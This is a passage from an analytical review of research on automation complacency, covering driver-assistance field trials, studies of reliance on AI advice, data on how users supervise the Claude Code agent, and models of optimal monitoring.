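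The study recorded a missed hazard, which is stronger evidence of harm than a wandering gaze. But drivers did not face the same emergency under manual control, so the study cannot show how many would have failed to respond without automation. An automated highway also gives drivers an unusually passive role, and some may have thought that intervening was not their job. De Waard and colleagues similarly concluded that drivers who have to take over when the system fails should not be passive, and that the failure should be obvious.

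*Reply to Comments on 'Driver Behavior in an Emergency Situation'* (de Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues, 1999) responds to other researchers' published comments on the experiment. It discusses the use of a simulator and whether drivers can take back control when something happens that the system has not detected. People may be more likely to wait and see what the automation does in a simulator, where there is no danger, than at speed on a real road.

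Trent Victor and colleagues tested drivers on a test track in 2018. The drivers supervised highly reliable automation for about half an hour, until they came to an obstacle that the car would not avoid. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) crashed into the obstacle while looking at it. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Many of those who crashed had apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

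This result complicates the use of gaze as a measure of safety. Drivers can miss a hazard because they look away, but they can also see it and respond too late because they expect the automation to act. A camera that tracks only gaze would not detect the second problem.

### Four weeks in a borrowed Volvo

Several field trials have followed drivers for weeks as they used *partial automation*, which controls a car's speed and steering together but requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over.

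For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with cameras inside. The car had adaptive cruise control, which controls speed and following distance, and Pilot Assist, which adds steering to keep the car in its lane. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they operated electronics by hand or took both hands off the wheel. Drivers became more disengaged the longer they used Pilot Assist. With adaptive cruise control alone, disengagement was similar to or lower than in manual driving.

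In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) extended the trial to 29 drivers in three groups. Group A provided the data for the 2021 paper, so only groups B and C can be used to test whether its result holds for other people. The researchers compared the first two weeks with the last two, using video from highways and other limited-access roads. Their main measure of distraction was the share of time drivers spent on secondary activities that used both their eyes and their hands, such as operating a phone, eating or grooming.

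| | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B seem to fit the claim about long experience. At first, these drivers were less distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, perhaps because they were cautious with a new system. By the last two weeks, they were more distracted with it. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start and changed little.

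The increase in groups A and B is based on very little driving, as the dataset contains only 1.0 hour of Pilot Assist use by group A in the last two weeks and 0.6 hours by group B. Group B's 24.7 per cent is about nine minutes of distraction, shared among at most ten people. The increase in the odds of distraction with Pilot Assist was statistically significant in group B but not in group A. The share of time that group A drove with both hands off the wheel did increase significantly, from 0.5 to 6.2 per cent, but 6.2 per cent of an hour is less than four minutes.

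Over the whole month, the dataset contains an average of about 16 minutes of Pilot Assist use per driver in group A, 18 minutes in group B and nearly three hours in group C. It leaves out other roads, low speeds and unusable video, so the drivers used the system for longer than this. Still, many of them used it less than "four weeks with the system" suggests. Groups A and B may have had fewer hours of experience than students in some of the laboratory experiments.

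Group C's flat trend might therefore hide an early change. Its drivers used Pilot Assist for an average of two hours in the first two weeks, many times longer than the others did in the whole month. They may have started cautiously and relaxed within a few days, which a two-week average could not show. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, the journal version of the work, that driving often on roads where the system works well may have led group C to disengage sooner. Analyzing the data by hours of use instead of weeks would help test this.

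Drivers also chose when to turn on Pilot Assist, and they used it less in the second half of the trial. If one driver is distracted 2 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, and both use the system for half an hour, their combined figure is 11 per cent. If the cautious driver then stops using it, the figure rises to 20 per cent, although neither driver has changed. Reagan and colleagues acknowledged that drivers who used the system cautiously and then gave it up probably increased the difference between automated and manual driving in the first trial.

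Drivers may also have got used to the borrowed car and the cameras. In group C, distraction in manual driving rose significantly over the month, from 15.2 to 18.7 per cent. The gap between Pilot Assist and manual driving therefore narrowed slightly in the group that used the automation most. This is not what the claim about long experience would predict, though it does not mean that the group's drivers became safer with Pilot Assist.

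### Changes to the software and training

Volvo dealers updated the software twice during routine maintenance, which the researchers had not requested. The first update, in June 2017, kept the automatic steering active on stretches where it had previously cut out. The second, in July 2018, made the warnings to hold the wheel more urgent. The researchers divided the drivers into groups around the updates, so the updates cannot explain changes within a group.

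They do complicate comparisons between groups, as do other changes. The researchers used different mileage requirements to recruit group C, and its drivers spent more than twice as many hours on the roads in the study as those in either other group. Training for groups A and B emphasised the limits of the automation, while training for group C emphasised its benefits and included a demonstration by a researcher. If what people are told affects how closely they monitor a system, as it did in the air traffic control experiment by Bowden and colleagues, the change in training could help explain why group C was so distracted from the start.

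In IIHS's research summary *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, Reagan said his team could not be sure the differences between groups were related to the software. He thought the main lesson was that all three groups were more distracted with the technology. The group averages support that conclusion for the last two weeks, but not for groups A and B in the first two weeks.

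Drivers who become distracted when using automation also do not always find driving less demanding. Amy McDonnell and colleagues, cited by Reagan and colleagues, measured drivers' mental workload soon after they first used partial automation and again after six weeks with the car. Workload was similar with and without automation at first, but after six weeks it was higher with automation than in manual driving. Between the two tests, workload with automation fell only on the simpler of two highways. How drivers adapt may therefore depend on the road as well as on how long they have used the system.

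### Learning the warnings of a Tesla

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied 14 people who drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had used partial automation before. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot, the car's partial automation, so they had far more experience with their system than most of the Volvo drivers had with theirs.

At the time, the car measured the turning force on the steering wheel as a sign of whether drivers were paying attention. If it did not detect enough force, it displayed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond, it played a series of tones. Finally, it slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip, which the researchers called a lockout.

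| Week | First alerts that did not escalate, per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

The alert rates are estimates from a statistical model, while the lockouts are counts. One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the decline in lockouts mostly reflects that driver.

Drivers triggered more first alerts but let fewer of them escalate. They seem to have learned how long they could ignore the car before that happened, which Mueller and colleagues describe as discovering "windows of opportunity" for other activities. Over time, drivers had more short lapses in attention and fewer long ones, so a single measure of disengagement could have risen or fallen depending on whether it counted short or long lapses.

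The rise in first alerts probably understates how much drivers changed. In the first week, they had at least one hand on the wheel at the start of 80 per cent of the alerts, but apparently were not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. By the fourth week, the figure was 43 per cent. Applying these percentages to the estimated alert rates suggests that alerts that began with both hands off the wheel rose from about 50 to about 190 per 1,000 miles. This calculation is rough because the researchers could not see drivers' hands in all the videos.

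Drivers' behavior around the first alerts also changed between the first and fourth weeks. The share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The share spent looking away from both the road and the display rose by nine points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving. These figures cover only the alerts and up to ten seconds on either side, so they do not show how attentive drivers were during the rest of the trip.

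Drivers ended first alerts about 0.4 seconds sooner in the fourth week than in the first. They took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on the wheel in both weeks, but in the fourth week they took their hands off again about a second sooner after the alert ended. Instead of putting a hand back on the wheel, some drivers nudged it with a knee or moved a scroll button, which the car also accepted as a sign of attention.

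The first alert could draw drivers' eyes away from the road. They looked at the road about 77 per cent of the time before the alert, but only 56 per cent during it, as they looked at the display in the centre of the car. Their gaze mostly returned to the road afterwards. A driver could therefore meet the system's requirements while watching traffic less.

Drivers learn from experience how the warnings work as well as how reliably the car steers. A driver who expects a warning before anything serious happens might look away more often, even if their trust in the steering has not changed. But Tesla's alerts responded to the driver's behaviour, so a driver who kept some force on the wheel might get no warning when the steering was about to fail.

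The trend also depends heavily on a few people. Drivers had an average of 276 alerts each, with a standard deviation of 381, so some must have had far more than others. The statistical model allowed alert rates to differ between drivers but assumed they changed in the same way for everyone. With only 14 drivers, the result may be less certain than the 3,858 alerts suggest.

Software updates may also have affected the result. The cars ran 12 versions of Tesla's operating system during the study, and the researchers did not examine how updates related to changes in behaviour. If an update changed the system during a driver's month, the driver's adjustment to it could look like an effect of experience. Drivers were also getting used to the car itself, and the researchers could not separate this from getting used to Autopilot.

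### Owners and borrowers

Most people who have used partial automation for years own the car, so a difference between them and people who have just borrowed one may not be due only to long experience. Owners chose the car, and often paid extra for the automation, so they may have trusted it more or enjoyed multitasking more from the start. Owners who dislike the system may also turn it off, which removes them from the data on people who use it.

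In a 2021 paper, Naomi Dunn and colleagues found that owners were distracted more often when they used partial automation than when they did not, while people who had borrowed cars for a few weeks did not follow this pattern. This contrast resembles the change over time in Volvo groups A and B, so it could come from experience, but it could also come from the kind of people who buy these cars.

Reagan and colleagues note that an MIT study of Tesla drivers by Alberto Morando and others found much more driving with both hands off the wheel than their own trial did. They also cite interviews by Sina Nordhoff and colleagues in which some Tesla owners described defeating the sensors to avoid warnings. These findings show that some owners misuse the systems, but they don't show how those owners behaved when the car was new. People who agree to be interviewed about Autopilot may be unusually enthusiastic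 about it.

Lending people cars avoids the bias of studying only those who chose to buy them, though volunteers are not a random sample of drivers either. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, followed drivers for six to eight weeks to see whether experience changed how often they activated partial automation. Following the same people from their first drive is a better way to study experience than comparing owners with newcomers. It would be better still to follow buyers for at least a year from the day they collect the car, and to record how much they trusted the automation before they used it.

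### Less attention and worse outcomes

The field trials by Reagan and colleagues and by Mueller and colleagues recorded whether drivers kept their hands on the wheel, what else they did while driving and, for the Tesla drivers, where they looked and how they responded to warnings. The trials did not measure how often drivers missed hazards, or whether they crashed more than they would have without automation. The experiments by de Waard and Victor recorded drivers failing to respond to hazards, but only over short periods of use. Neither kind of study tested whether weeks of experience make drivers miss more hazards.

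These field trials were too small to measure an effect on crashes. US police record roughly one crash for every 500,000 miles driven. Reagan and colleagues analysed about 8,600 miles, including manual driving, and Mueller and colleagues about 12,200 miles with Autopilot. At the national rate, we would expect about 0.04 crashes in the two trials combined, so the most likely number would have been zero even if automation had doubled or halved the risk.

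Distraction is still a good reason for concern. In manual driving, activities that take drivers' eyes off the road and hands off the wheel increase the risk of a crash. Longer glances away also give a hazard more time to develop. Reagan and colleagues cite a 2023 simulator study by Chris Schwarz and others in which drivers who took up secondary activities while using partial automation then did not recover from an unexpected failure, even though the researchers had told them to watch for one.

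But drivers tend to pick quiet moments to look away, and the automation may brake or steer correctly while they do. Eating at the wheel could therefore be less dangerous with partial automation, even if drivers do it more often. Reagan and colleagues similarly say that the same activity should in principle be safer with the car's support, but that nobody had demonstrated this when they wrote and misuse could cancel the benefit.

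MIT researchers Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) examined where 14 drivers looked and how they controlled the car when a hands-free system switched itself off, in *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving*. Drivers looked for information, apparently to find out why the system had switched off or what state it was in, which can delay their return to watching the road. The car had signalled the change to these drivers, whereas a driver gets no such prompt when a system keeps running while it steers towards an obstacle.

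Whether less attention leads to worse outcomes depends on how much the automation does for the driver. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the share of hazards a driver fails to deal with in manual driving, and *m*<sub>1</sub> the share they fail to deal with when using automation, among hazards that the automation does not handle itself. If the automation handles a share *s* of all hazards and creates no new ones, the driver and car together do at least as well as the driver alone when

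(1 − *s*) × *m*<sub>1</sub> ≤ *m*<sub>0</sub>.

For example, if automation makes drivers three times as likely to miss the hazards left to them, it must handle at least two-thirds of all hazards to keep the total number missed from rising. If the automation also causes hazards, by steering out of a lane or braking unnecessarily, it must handle a larger share. Where drivers keep their hands and eyes is only indirect evidence about *m*<sub>1</sub>, and neither the Volvo nor the Tesla trial estimated *s* or *m*<sub>0</sub>.

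## AI advisers and agents at work

An autopilot or an engine alarm does the same narrow job every day, so its users can learn roughly how well it works. AI tools for office work are harder to judge. People may ask a chatbot for a contract summary in the morning and a spreadsheet formula in the afternoon, and its answers are equally fluent whether they are right or wrong. An AI agent also takes actions, such as editing files and running programs. Companies regularly replace the underlying model, sometimes with little visible change.

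Researchers have still applied the claim about reliability and experience to these tools, often citing an experiment that is older than the tools and tested a much simpler kind of AI.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In the early 2020s, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters for *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* and asked each to screen 44 job applications. They had to decide whether to interview each candidate for a software job, judging only by mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each decision had a right answer.

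Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work alone or with one of three AI advisers. Two were prediction algorithms, one right about 85 per cent of the time and the other about 75 per cent. The third was always right because it passed on the test results. He told recruiters how accurate their adviser was. They first judged 12 applications with feedback, the last eight with the AI, and then 32 without feedback. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 based on accuracy. The results below cover the last 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

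| | Followed the AI | Right decisions | Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| 75% accurate AI | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| 85% accurate AI | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Perfect AI | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 8.1 |

(The figures for the AI groups are estimates from his statistical models.)

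Dell'Acqua concluded that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs "fell asleep at the wheel" and judged candidates less accurately. But their share of right decisions was one percentage point lower than that of recruiters with the worse AI, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.52) and compatible with anything from about two points higher to four points lower. The confidence-weighted measure showed a borderline difference (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls), but a group can score higher on it by being more confident in its right answers, without getting more answers right.

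The difference in time was much clearer. Recruiters with the 85 per cent AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the 75 per cent AI spent ten seconds more. The weaker AI seems to have made people work harder, but the better one did not make them work noticeably less than they would have alone, so "asleep" does not describe them well. The groups opened similar amounts of information, so the extra time may have gone into deciding whether to overrule the AI.

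Dell'Acqua did not report failure detection, but the table allows a rough estimate. Recruiters with the 85 per cent AI would have rejected about half of its wrong recommendations and 22 per cent of its correct ones. Recruiters with the 75 per cent AI would have rejected 95 per cent of its wrong recommendations and 31 per cent of its correct ones. These estimates fit the claim, but people who were right only 72 per cent of the time on their own are unlikely to have recognised nearly every mistake, so one of the published figures may not mean quite what it appears to.

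### Why better AI could lead to worse decisions

Dell'Acqua also offered a mathematical model. A recruiter can follow the AI for free or pay a cost *C* in effort to find the right answer with certainty. If *P* is the probability that a candidate is good, given the AI's signal, the recruiter makes the effort only when

*C* ≤ *P* ≤ 1 − *C*.

A more precise AI pushes *P* towards 0 or 1 more often, so the recruiter checks fewer cases. Errors occur only when the AI is neither useless nor perfect, because the recruiter checks everyone when the AI is useless, and a perfect AI makes no mistakes. Improving a poor AI can therefore lower joint performance.

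This result depends on people being much more accurate than the AI when they make an effort. In the experiment, unaided recruiters were right 72 per cent of the time, so many would have gained more by always following the better AI, which was 85 per cent accurate, than by staying alert. Collins (2024) made this objection in *Human-AI collaboration*, noting that recruiters' changes to that AI's recommendations reduced accuracy from 85 to about 74 per cent.

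Collins also doubted that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he was more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. The instructions for the two AIs differed in more than the stated accuracy. Participants read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". Collins proposed an experiment that combined these descriptions with different accuracy levels. Nobody appears to have published one, but in 2026 the HBS AI Institute at Harvard used the recruiter experiment as a guide to what might happen to people who oversee AI agents.

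The experiment is also weak evidence about experience. Dell'Acqua attributed the benefit of the 75 per cent AI mainly to recruiters who said they had considerable experience in recruitment. Their accuracy was 3.1 points higher with this AI than without AI, compared with 0.4 points for less experienced recruiters, but the difference between those gains could easily be due to chance. None of the recruiters had used these advisers before. Over the 32 applications, the extra time spent by users of the 75 per cent AI fell from about 12 seconds to eight, while their accuracy hardly changed.

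### How well people reject wrong advice

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, tested a wider range of reliability. Thirty-six students sorted shapes, some easy and some difficult, into circles and ellipses over three one-hour sessions. They had an aid that was right 82 per cent of the time in one session, an aid that was right 50 per cent of the time in another, and no aid in the remaining session. They received feedback after every trial.

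The aids generally did not make people more efficient, even when the advice was right, though correct advice helped more with difficult shapes. Wrong advice slowed people down, which suggests they noticed that it conflicted with what they saw. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues mixed aids of different reliability at random. The aid's reliability then mattered less, and whether its advice was right on that trial mattered more. This resembles the earlier finding that people supervising several displays hardly adjusted to the reliability of each one.

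However, the analysis of the first experiment is a poor test of complacency. Zhang and colleagues excluded four students who got fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when the 82 per cent aid was wrong, because they took such low scores as a sign that the students were not engaged in the task. But students who relied too much on the aid would score just as low.

Other experiments show that people can be poor at separating good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants worked with an AI that was right on 75 per cent of trials. They overrode correct advice on 20.8 per cent of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7 per cent, which means they rejected about 28 per cent of the correct advice and 39 per cent of the wrong advice. They followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice on about 64 per cent of trials, while always following the AI would have been right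 on 75 per cent.

Blind agreement can look like good judgement when the system is accurate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure reliance, warns that people who accept everything from such a system perform well but are only complying with it.

Results can be hard to interpret even when researchers report responses to correct and wrong advice separately. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions from a low-confidence subset. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by a non-significant 5.3 points on questions it had answered wrongly. The paper calls this over-reliance, but the help did not make people less accurate on the questions the AI had answered wrongly, and poor answers would be expected to help less than good ones.

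People also reject correct advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams in a question-answering contest missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer, and switched from their own correct answer to a wrong one 1.7 per cent of the time. Strong teams tended to use the AI too little and weak teams too much. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5 per cent of the time. A second AI system is therefore not always a useful check, because people may treat its agreement as confirmation.

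Task expertise seems to give some protection against wrong AI advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about teaching. When the AI showed only a wrong label, tutors chose wrongly 66 per cent of the time and the online recruits 75.5 per cent. People who had no suggestions also got some of the same questions wrong, though significantly fewer, so the AI did not cause all of these errors.

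Incentives also affect how people use AI advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who had access to AI but no reward for accuracy answered more questions than people without AI, yet got fewer right. Some must have abandoned correct answers for wrong suggestions. With a reward for accuracy, people asked the AI less often and answered more accurately. Results from volunteers who lose nothing by being wrong should therefore be treated with care.

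Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They concluded that professional expertise, knowledge of AI and the effort needed for verification all influence automation bias, and that the AI's explanations often do little to reduce it. The review combines healthcare with other fields and treats complacency and automation bias as one thing, so its totals are weak evidence about non-clinical work or about monitoring in particular. It also excluded preprints and conference papers, where much AI research appears.

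### Using the same assistant for weeks

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most studies in this area last one session. It describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time, although they recognised its flaws. Growing trust does not necessarily mean that people have stopped noticing failures, because they can learn that a tool makes certain mistakes and still decide that it is worth using.

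Other studies that followed people over time also found that their opinions of AI improved. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated a chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions, whichever version they used. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that they came to see AI as more reliable, but their views on data safety and the ethics of using it did not change in the same way. Someone may therefore come to trust a chatbot's answers more and still refuse to give it confidential files.

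*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports large early surges in how much people valued and used chatbots, after which failures had surprisingly little effect. Trust may therefore not rise a little with each success and fall with each failure. The paper's explanation is that people were weighing what the tool let them do against the possible harm from errors. If so, they might keep using a chatbot after a bad mistake because they still find it useful, even if they haven't forgiven the mistake.

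These studies measured opinions and use, so neither shows whether people catch fewer errors. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) comes somewhat closer to testing this. It reports a month-long study in which people discussed news stories with an AI. Agreement with the AI rose from 23.0 to 28.5 per cent, while signs of independent thinking stayed at about 7 per cent. According to the paper, this may indicate over-reliance on AI.

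But nearly all of the rise in agreement came in the first two weeks. Over the same period, the rate at which people questioned the AI rose from 12.8 to 17.7 per cent, then fell to 15.6 per cent. More agreement is also reasonable if the AI is usually right. To show that people got worse at catching the AI's errors, the researchers would have had to plant similar wrong answers at the beginning and end of the month and count how many of them people rejected.

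### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its AI coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. At that rate, they get more practice in a week than participants in many laboratory studies get in total.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise the agent Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can instead approve all actions automatically and interrupt the agent to redirect it. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Measured by turns, each lasting from when the agent starts work until it stops, the interruption rate rose from 5 per cent among people with around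 ten sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users.

The first trend looks like complacency and the second like the opposite, but Anthropic attributes both to a change in how people supervise. New users who approve every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Counting only approvals would make them look careless, even if they were following the work closely.

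The change could be sensible. People who have to approve dozens of harmless actions may soon approve them all without reading, and watching the overall direction instead may help them notice that the agent has misunderstood the task. But the figures don't show how many people watch. The 9 per cent average might combine some users who interrupt often with others who start the agent and leave the room. The rise also may not be large in practical terms. In its report on the study, The Decoder said that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

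The shift to automatic approval probably does not explain the whole increase in interruptions. If the interruption rate under each approval method stayed fixed while automatic approval rose from 20 to 40 per cent, users would have to interrupt about 1 per cent of manually approved turns and 21 per cent of automatically approved turns to raise the overall rate from 5 to 9 per cent. Such a large gap seems unlikely, although the calculation is rough because Anthropic counted approval by session and interruptions by turn. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

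Interruptions are also a poor measure of failure detection. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent). They interrupted in 17 per cent of cases because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14 per cent because they had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. The corrections include only problems that users noticed. An AI model classified the reasons for interrupting, and Anthropic's staff could not read the conversations because of privacy restrictions.

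As with the car owners, the trend could also partly reflect who kept using the agent. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026. A person needed to average almost five sessions a day to reach 750 by then. People who disliked the agent, or never trusted it enough to let it run, probably stopped long before that.

Anthropic measured its own product using data that outsiders cannot check. It also sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that regulators should not require people to approve every action. Anthropic does acknowledge that the default settings, harder tasks and the nature of software work could each explain some of the pattern. Code is much easier to check than a legal opinion, for example, because programmers can run it.

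### Mistakes that give no sign

People can step in effectively only if they can tell that something has gone wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people who completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code that visibly failed its checks, or code that passed them despite a hidden defect.

Participants easily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the problem. Others saw evidence of the defect but misread it, much like the students in the life-support experiment who opened the right readings but didn't notice what they showed.

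The researchers had first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said they examined an AI tool's work at first but, once satisfied with it, handed the job over and became "mindless". Another started checking more after an AI cited an article that did not exist, an everyday example of the first-failure effect. Several had chosen to check less when little was at stake. These accounts are consistent with the claim that success reduces checking, but 12 people's recollections of their own habits cannot show how often this happens or how many errors it causes.

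Giving people more information about an agent's work does not necessarily help them check it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies on checking agents' work, reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. People who saw a long display of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

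*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing finished output cannot reliably catch an agent's errors and that people need to supervise the agent while it works. This favors the experienced users' method, provided they are actually watching. But hidden defects are just as hard to notice while the agent is writing them. However programmers approve the agent's actions, they need a test designed to expose that kind of defect if they want to catch it.

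### When the model changes

On a ship, long experience with a system usually means years with the same equipment. With a chatbot, the company may replace the underlying model but keep the same name and screen, so someone who has used the product for two years might have used the current model for only two weeks. They still know how to operate the product, but the good answers they got before the change are evidence of the old model's reliability, not the new one's.

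*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) happened to record such a break. For 30 days, the researchers put the same questions to five chatbots, including one from the French company Mistral. On 27 September, Mistral's chatbot switched to a new version of the service, where its "Think" mode became a toggle and the company no longer stated which model was behind it. Its scores for presidential actions moved much closer to those of the other four chatbots in a single step, with the average gap falling from 0.85 to 0.51.

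A regular user would have seen little change beyond a renamed option. The new judgments were more cautious, but nobody can say whether they were more accurate, because such questions have no agreed answers. On a second set of questions, about possible reforms, the gap to the other chatbots stayed at 0.75. A model can therefore change on one kind of question but not on another, and a user who asked only the second kind might conclude that the model was the same.

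Language models' answers to the same question also vary without any update, so one surprising answer is weak evidence that a model has been updated. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) argues that a single, definitive-looking answer hides this variation and can make people think the model is more certain than it is.

Long experience could make people slower to lose trust in an AI that gets worse. In the trust model introduced earlier, with the same invented numbers, a person who has seen 200 correct answers has a trust level of 0.99. Suppose an update reduces the AI's reliability to 80 per cent, and the next 20 answers include four wrong ones. The experienced user's trust falls only to 0.91, because it averages over answers from before and after the update. A newcomer who sees the same 20 answers ends at 0.45, close to where trust in such a system would eventually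 settle.

Some evidence suggests that people carry trust across updates. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and others in which users often kept their trust when an update made performance worse, and work by Pareek and others in which telling people about an update helped to repair trust after failures. In Anthropic's data, the longest Claude Code turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, with no sharp jumps when new models appeared, so people apparently did not go back to short trials with each release. But these were the longest one in a thousand turns, so they are weak evidence about the typical user.

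An update can leave more errors in the finished work even when the new model makes fewer errors than the old one. In another invented example, the old model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, nearly all of them calculations. Its user has learned to check calculations and catches nine errors in ten, so 1 per cent of the finished work is wrong. The new model is wrong in only 5 per cent of cases, but in places the user doesn't think to check. The user catches one error in ten, so 4.5 per cent of the finished work is wrong.

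*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for cases where users can't see what an update has changed. It describes earlier findings that the joint performance of people and AI can drop sharply after an update, then recover as users learn how the new model behaves. The drop can occur without complacency, because a careful user with an outdated understanding of the system would also look for errors in the wrong places. If each update arrives before users have adjusted to the last one, they may never understand the system accurately.

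Updates can also leave people too cautious. Someone who gave up on a chatbot because it kept inventing references may still avoid it long after a new model has largely fixed the problem. They could check for improvement by keeping a few dozen questions from their own work with known answers, including some that the old model got wrong, and asking them again after each update. Researchers detected the change in Mistral's chatbot because they had been asking it the same questions every day.

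## When less checking is over-reliance

Checking an automated system takes time and attention that could go to other work. Someone who verifies every answer from a chatbot gains little from using it, and a ship's officer who spends a whole watch comparing two position receivers isn't keeping a lookout. So it makes sense to check a reliable system less than an unreliable one. Most experiments on missed failures don't set a standard for how much less, so they can't show when reduced checking becomes over-reliance.

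### Missing a failure while looking often enough

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection in 2000, and Moray developed it in 2003. They started from the fact that people can read only about one display at a time. Someone monitoring several displays does best by deciding how often to check each one based on how quickly it changes, how likely it is to show a problem, and how serious a missed problem would be. But even with the best schedule, each display goes unwatched some of the time, and a short fault can start and end between looks. If the best schedule allows one look at a gauge every 20 seconds, a person who follows it exactly will miss about half of the faults that last ten seconds.

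A missed failure therefore doesn't show that anyone was complacent. To show that, a researcher has to work out how often an optimal observer would have looked, and then find that the person looked less often. Moray called people who look less than the optimum "complacent", those who look more "sceptical", and those who match it "eutactic". The definition of complacency in Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review also requires monitoring below some optimum.

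Moray and Inagaki also objected to the blame implied by the word "complacency". In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they wrote that so-called complacent behaviour may be the fault of poor system design.

However, a missed failure does the same damage whether the person was careless or had divided their attention as well as anyone could. A company deciding whether to install a system may only need to know how often people detect failures. To improve that rate, it also needs to know why they miss them. Training or reminders may help people who check too seldom. But if people already divide their attention as well as possible, telling them to watch one display more closely will make them miss more on the others. They would need a better alarm, fewer tasks or a second person.

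### An optimum for the gauge task

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson worked out such an optimum for the flight simulation that Parasuraman and colleagues used in 1993. They first had people look at one window at a time, at intervals set by a metronome, and recorded performance on each task. From these results they estimated a curve for each of the three tasks, showing how much performance suffered as people looked at its window less. Each curve ran from 0 if a person looked at nothing else to 1 if they never looked at the window. The measure was the share of automation failures missed for the gauges, and the share of time outside the limits for tracking and fuel.

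They then looked for the schedule with the lowest total cost, that is, the values that minimise

*C*<sub>gauges</sub>(*x*) + *C*<sub>tracking</sub>(*y*) + *C*<sub>fuel</sub>(*z*), with *x* + *y* + *z* ≤ 1,

where *x*, *y* and *z* are looks per second and each look lasts one second. The best schedule was a look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, at tracking every 1.5 seconds and at fuel every 8.5 seconds. It was almost the same whether the automation was 87.5 or 56.25 per cent reliable.

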